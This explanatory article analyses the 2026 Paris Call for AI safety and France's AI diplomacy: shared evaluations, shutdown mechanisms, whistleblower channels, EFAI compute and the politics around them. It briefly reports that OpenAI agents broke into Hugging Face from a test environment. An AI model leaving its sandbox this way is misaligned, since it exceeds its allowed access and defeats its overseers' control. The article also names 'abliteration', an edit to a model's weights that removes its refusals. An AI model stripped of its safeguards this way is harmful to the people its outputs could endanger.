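The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. The framework should focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories expect help from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI in several countries.

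The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results. The repository is one of the few promises in the Call that an outsider could easily check. Its value will depend on how much the signatories treat as sensitive, since they can most easily withhold the results that matter most for security.

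#### Responsibility and the means to shut models down

The strongest sentence in the Call commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under their oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on each country's standards. President Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all American.

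Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. A company that allows little outside testing today could therefore argue that it already complies.

The signatories commit more firmly to "fail-safe mechanisms" for restricting, pausing or shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A rule that applied only to released products would have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. The limit to models "within their control" leaves out downloaded copies of open-weight models, which the developer cannot switch off. The signatories come closest to this problem when they acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering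 a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They do not say what to do about it, and they also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, a balance that suits France given Mistral's business.

Developers inside the companies recognise the importance of real-time monitoring, rigorous testing and reporting lines that protect their researchers. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

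#### Incidents and whistleblowers

The language on incidents is much weaker. The signatories say rapid alert systems are essential, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing information on serious ones. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Bengio and Altman had both asked for more in September.

Under the Call, governments commit to offering secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds without fear of retaliation. For many employees of the largest signatory companies, however, the relevant government is that of the United States, which has made no commitments under the Call.

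| Proposal to the Security Council | Made by | What the Paris Call contains |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards for testing frontier models | Altman, Amodei | A commitment to a common framework |
| Shared definitions and reporting of incidents | Bengio, Altman | Recognition of their value; signatories will explore a mechanism |
| Verification of what models can do | Amodei | A stated priority, and qualified support for independent evaluators |
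| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | No ban, but a focus on such misuse in evaluations |
| No building of systems without strong evidence of safety | Altman | No such condition; developers must have the means to shut models down |
| Licensing of frontier AI | Bengio | Nothing |

### Does the Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, thinks so, according to Stanciuc, who also notes that the Call contains no shared limits on risk. Such a limit would require every developer to stop training a model or withhold its release if a test showed a specified result, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In September 2025, CeSIA helped launch a public appeal for governments to agree on international "red lines" of this kind for AI by the end of 2026.

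Macron defends the Call by saying that everyone present agreed to evaluate the most advanced models better, share warnings about serious incidents and make developers more accountable. He described the evaluations as "independent and public", but the developers accepted more qualified wording. A better defence is that common limits are of little use without common tests, because if two laboratories measure the same danger differently, one will report a breach where the other reports none.

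This is a fair reason to begin with evaluation. But CeSIA's objection still stands, because the signatories could have set a date for agreeing on limits, or at least stated that limits were the aim. Under the declaration, a developer could run every test, publish an alarming result and still be free not to use its working shutdown mechanism. The declaration also has no deadlines, no secretariat and no procedure for checking compliance.

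Companies had already promised more than the Paris Call in one respect. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Google and Meta, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each had to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and not develop or deploy a model that exceeded it. The Paris Call cites these commitments as groundwork but does not turn the companies' separate thresholds into a common one. Its main additions are the public repository, the governments' promise to whistleblowers, and shutdown mechanisms that cover training and internal use.

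The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the UN little to do. It mentions the Security Council meeting as part of the groundwork, and the full declaration assigns no task to the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. France had asked for common rules within the UN in September, but by November it was relying on willing governments, national regulators and the companies themselves.

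### From Paris to the G20

Britain has the clearest plan for a next step. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027, as Miliband had promised at the Security Council. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, so it overlaps heavily with the Paris Call.

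The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, none of which signed in Paris, as well as Germany and Italy. It also works by consensus, and Washington has said it opposes new global structures for AI. A voluntary text on incidents and testing may still be possible, since the G20 agreed on AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term. The kind of limits CeSIA wants would be much harder to obtain.

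## What is France's "third way", and which countries have joined it?

France sought common rules with the United States and China at the UN while urging other countries not to depend on either for AI. Commentators often call this a "third way". French leaders have long used the phrase for their foreign policy, especially in the Indo-Pacific, but it is not the name of a programme that countries can join. In 2026 Macron more often talked about independence. In Kuala Lumpur on 17 November, he rejected French submission to either power (Noude, 2026, *En Malaisie, Macron refuse que la France devienne « vassal »*).

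France's "third way" combines two claims, and a country could easily accept one without the other. The first is that France, Europe and their partners can build and run advanced AI without permission from Washington or Beijing. The second is that they can govern it in their own way, with more regulation than the United States wants and less state control than China exercises.

France has been more consistent about technology than about rules. At Davos in January 2026, Macron argued for investment in AI and for "European preference", or favouring European suppliers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026). On rules, he promised in February 2025 to simplify European regulation and "resynchronise" with the rest of the world, and that November he and the German chancellor asked for a one-year delay to parts of the EU's AI Act. By 25 September 2026 he wanted an international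 organisation for AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). Incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer probably explain much of the change, but a partner that had adopted the French approach to rules in 2025 would already have had to revise it.

### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in a series that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the safety of frontier models. France widened the agenda to jobs, energy, culture and AI in the public interest. Macron invited India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to co-chair, which gave a large developing country a say in the agenda. India hosted the next summit.

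Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission supported the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Seven of the states were African: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The signatories wanted wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and a smaller environmental footprint, but accepted no obligations. Britain did not sign because it wanted more on governance and security. By contrast, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned governments against technology deals with authoritarian regimes.

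Signing does not show that a country has joined a third way. China signed, although the third way is supposed to offer an alternative to China and the United States, and many other signatories rely heavily on American AI companies.

People worried about catastrophic risks thought France had pushed safety aside. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The developers that accepted the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris meeting. Several did, but the declaration only noted the promises and included no assessment of whether companies had kept them.

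France argued in its defence that a summit about extreme risks alone had little to offer countries that lacked computing power, data in their own languages or trained staff. That seems to explain why so many governments signed, but not why the summit couldn't have addressed both extreme risks and these countries' needs. The Paris Call of November 2026 put evaluation and loss of control back at the centre of French diplomacy.

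### Current AI and the summit in New Delhi

The Paris summit's main offshoot was Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest. It funds things that companies have little reason to provide, such as open datasets, shared tools and ways to hold AI systems to account. Governments including France, Germany, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria supported the launch, as did philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce.

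Current AI started with commitments of $400 million, 16% of its five-year target of $2.5 billion. That is a lot of money for datasets in neglected languages. The foundation never aimed to build models that compete with American ones, which would require far more.

India held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Macron attended, defended Europe as a place for innovation as well as rules, and urged India to join the countries restricting children's access to social media. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including China and, unlike at France's summit, the United States and Britain. But the declaration was voluntary and mostly about access and development, and Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

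That week India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. Australia, Singapore and South Korea had already joined. India seems to want good relations with several suppliers and does not see France as a replacement for the United States.

### The shared model

Macron made his most ambitious proposal on 22 September 2026, in his last speech to the UN General Assembly as president and the day before the Security Council discussed AI. He asked countries that value their independence to build an "open-source frontier model" together, so that none would become the "vassal" of a great power (remarks reproduced from France 24 in Ya Libnan's *Macron urges world to 'stand firm' against 'abuse of power by empires'*, 2026). They would pool their computing power and investment capacity and share the result, according to the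 Bulgarian newspaper *Duma*. Donald Trump had rejected global regulation of AI in his own speech to the Assembly hours earlier.

Macron names no countries, budget or date in either report. He gave a better idea of whom he had in mind in an interview about his record, which Walt (2026) published in TIME in December as *Emmanuel Macron Defends His Legacy*. His "coalition of the independent" would bring together European states, Canada, Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and some African countries, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. But this is a proposal for foreign policy in general, and four of the countries on the list belong to Pax Silica. Macron also thinks that France and Canada can rival the United States and China in AI, as Bolt (2026) reported in *French President Emmanuel Macron Thinks French and Canadian AI Can Rival*. No government appears to have publicly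 offered money or computing time for the shared model.

One difficulty with the proposal, apart from funding, is that countries can already download capable open-weight models from China and run them on their own machines, where nobody else can switch them off. A shared model would have to offer something more, such as better coverage of neglected languages or a say in how it is trained. The most valuable benefit would probably be assurance that new versions will keep coming, since a Chinese company can stop publishing its models at any time.

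The other difficulty is safety, because the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call would not work on downloaded copies of the shared model, and users could remove its safeguards. Supporters of open models reply that openness lets outside researchers find flaws, and that secrecy concentrates power in a few companies. Both arguments have some merit, but they are weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. France has not said what test a shared model would have to pass before release.

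### African partners and the children's coalition

Kenya has been France's most consistent African partner on AI. It signed the Paris declaration, supported Current AI and joined the AI discussion at the G7 summit in Evian. It also co-hosted the Africa-France summit in Nairobi in May 2026, the first held in an English-speaking country.

Kenya and France's other African partners have mainly gained a place in the discussion. That has some value, since African governments had little part in the early work on AI governance, but it does not address their most practical problem, a shortage of computing power. The UN Development Programme reported in 2024 that only about 5% of Africa's AI specialists had access to the computing power they needed. Cassava Technologies, an African company, is making one of the larger attempts to change this by building data centres with Nvidia's chips. African governments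 therefore have no particular reason to seek computing power through France.

France has had more success with a narrower subject. On 22 September 2026, France and its co-chairs, Spain, Kenya and Australia, presented the roadmap of a coalition on children's rights and protection in the age of AI. Twenty-six states and eight UN entities support it, according to the Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition* (2026).

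Three of the four co-chairs had similar policies at home. Australia has barred children under 16 from major social media platforms since December 2025, and the French and Spanish governments have pursued age limits. Kenya's role as the fourth co-chair makes it harder to dismiss the coalition as a project of rich countries. Few governments oppose protecting children, and the United States supported a similar call at the G7. The coalition is good evidence that France can bring governments together, but little evidence that they would depend on French or European technology.

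### What Europe has put on the table

Only European governments have so far committed substantial resources to something like Macron's proposal. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, initial funding is more than 1 billion euros and work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

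The launch coincided with a Paris summit that Macron co-chaired with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. According to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026), the summit brought together eight large companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. They promised to work together on projects to speed up European AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes Macron as saying that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he also wanted more public and private investment.

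| Initiative | Who takes part | What they have committed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Political support for shared aims |
| Current AI | Governments including France, Germany, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, with foundations and companies | 400 million dollars at launch |
| Children's coalition | France, Spain, Kenya and Australia as co-chairs; 26 states in support | A roadmap |
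| Shared open frontier model | No country publicly committed | Nothing known |
| EFAI | Seven EU countries and the European Commission | Computing time and more than 1 billion euros |

### Is it enough for a frontier model?

EFAI would have 100 million GPU hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). That is equivalent to running about 11,400 GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models, nonstop for a year. The American company xAI already had some 200,000 GPUs at a single site in 2025.

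Meta used about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. EFAI could train roughly three models of that size a year on the same chips. But Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. If that trend continued, a frontier model in mid-2027 would need at least sixty times as much as Llama 3.1, or more than 1.8 billion hours on an H100. Newer chips do several times more work per hour, but a single training run would probably still take more than EFAI's whole allocation for a year.

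EFAI's present budget also looks too small for a frontier model. The private commitments come to 160 million euros a year. In mid-2024, Amodei said that models then in training cost up to about 1 billion dollars, and he expected some to cost 10 billion or more within a few years. His estimates are rough, and as a developer he has an interest in people believing that the business is expensive, but they would have to be very wrong for EFAI to afford such a model.

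This is less damaging to EFAI than to the proposal for a shared model. EFAI is meant to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, and Le Fil IA describes it as an open, non-profit laboratory. This research depends more on many small experiments than on a single enormous training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024, and it was competitive with much more expensive models. The company reported using fewer than 3 million GPU hours for V3's final training, though this figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts. A better design could make the third way affordable, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find one.

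Other European AI plans involve larger sums. Nineteen EU countries want to put more than 10 billion euros into industrial AI through an EU procedure that lets governments subsidise projects of common interest (Krempl, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, 2026). The EU has also opened a call for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, July 2026). The Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips for each. A single centre of that size would provide nearly nine times EFAI's computing time.

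The total may therefore be large enough, but governments have divided it among many countries, industries and purposes, and the gigafactories still have to be built. To develop a shared frontier model, governments would have to give one project much of the capacity that national companies and researchers also want. Macron's UN speech did not explain why they would agree to that.

### American chips and Gulf money

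Nvidia, an American company, will supply the chips for most of this computing power. It is also investing almost $10 billion in Europe while France pursues AI sovereignty, according to Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026). The investment gives Europe more capacity but makes it more dependent on one foreign supplier.

The United States has already moved to restrict other countries' access to American AI technology. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Luxembourg and Poland, two of EFAI's seven founders. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, which showed that Washington could cut off software as well as chips.

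Europe has some leverage of its own. ASML, a Dutch company and the largest investor in Mistral's 2025 funding round, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But its machines contain American technology, and the US government has already pressed the Dutch government to restrict their sale to China. Europe would find it very difficult to use ASML against the United States without harming itself.

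France has turned to the Gulf for much of the money. In February 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest 30 to 50 billion euros in a project built around a giant data centre in France. The Emirati fund MGX later joined Mistral, Nvidia and the French public investment bank in planning a campus near Paris. The sums are far larger than EFAI's. Emirati funding is also hard to reconcile with the principles of Macron's coalition, which include liberal democracy, according to the Ukrainian site ForUA. The Emirates have their own close AI partnership with the United States, so their money does little to reduce American influence on France.

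The effort still has value, because independence comes in degrees. A data centre in France is subject to French law and runs on largely nuclear electricity. If Washington blocks sales of new chips, those already installed remain useful until they wear out or become obsolete. A French hospital that can switch between Mistral and an American model is in a stronger position than one with a single supplier, even if both models run on Nvidia's hardware. These advantages are a reasonable case for reducing dependence, but they fall well short of the independence from both powers that Macron offered other countries at the UN.

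### What the 2027 election could change

Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, and his successor will take office in May 2027, around the time EFAI is due to start work. The presidential candidates broadly agree that France must prepare for AI's economic and social effects, but they disagree about how to achieve technological sovereignty and what role Europe should play in it, according to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026).

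The disagreement about Europe probably matters most for the third way. The National Rally, the far-right party that has long wanted to take powers back from the EU, could support French companies and data centres but lose interest in a laboratory shared with six other countries. A more pro-European president would probably keep EFAI, which has partners, money and a Commission role. The shared frontier model has none of these yet and depends much more on Macron. The children's coalition is safer, since Spain, Kenya and Australia could continue it even if France's next president took little interest.
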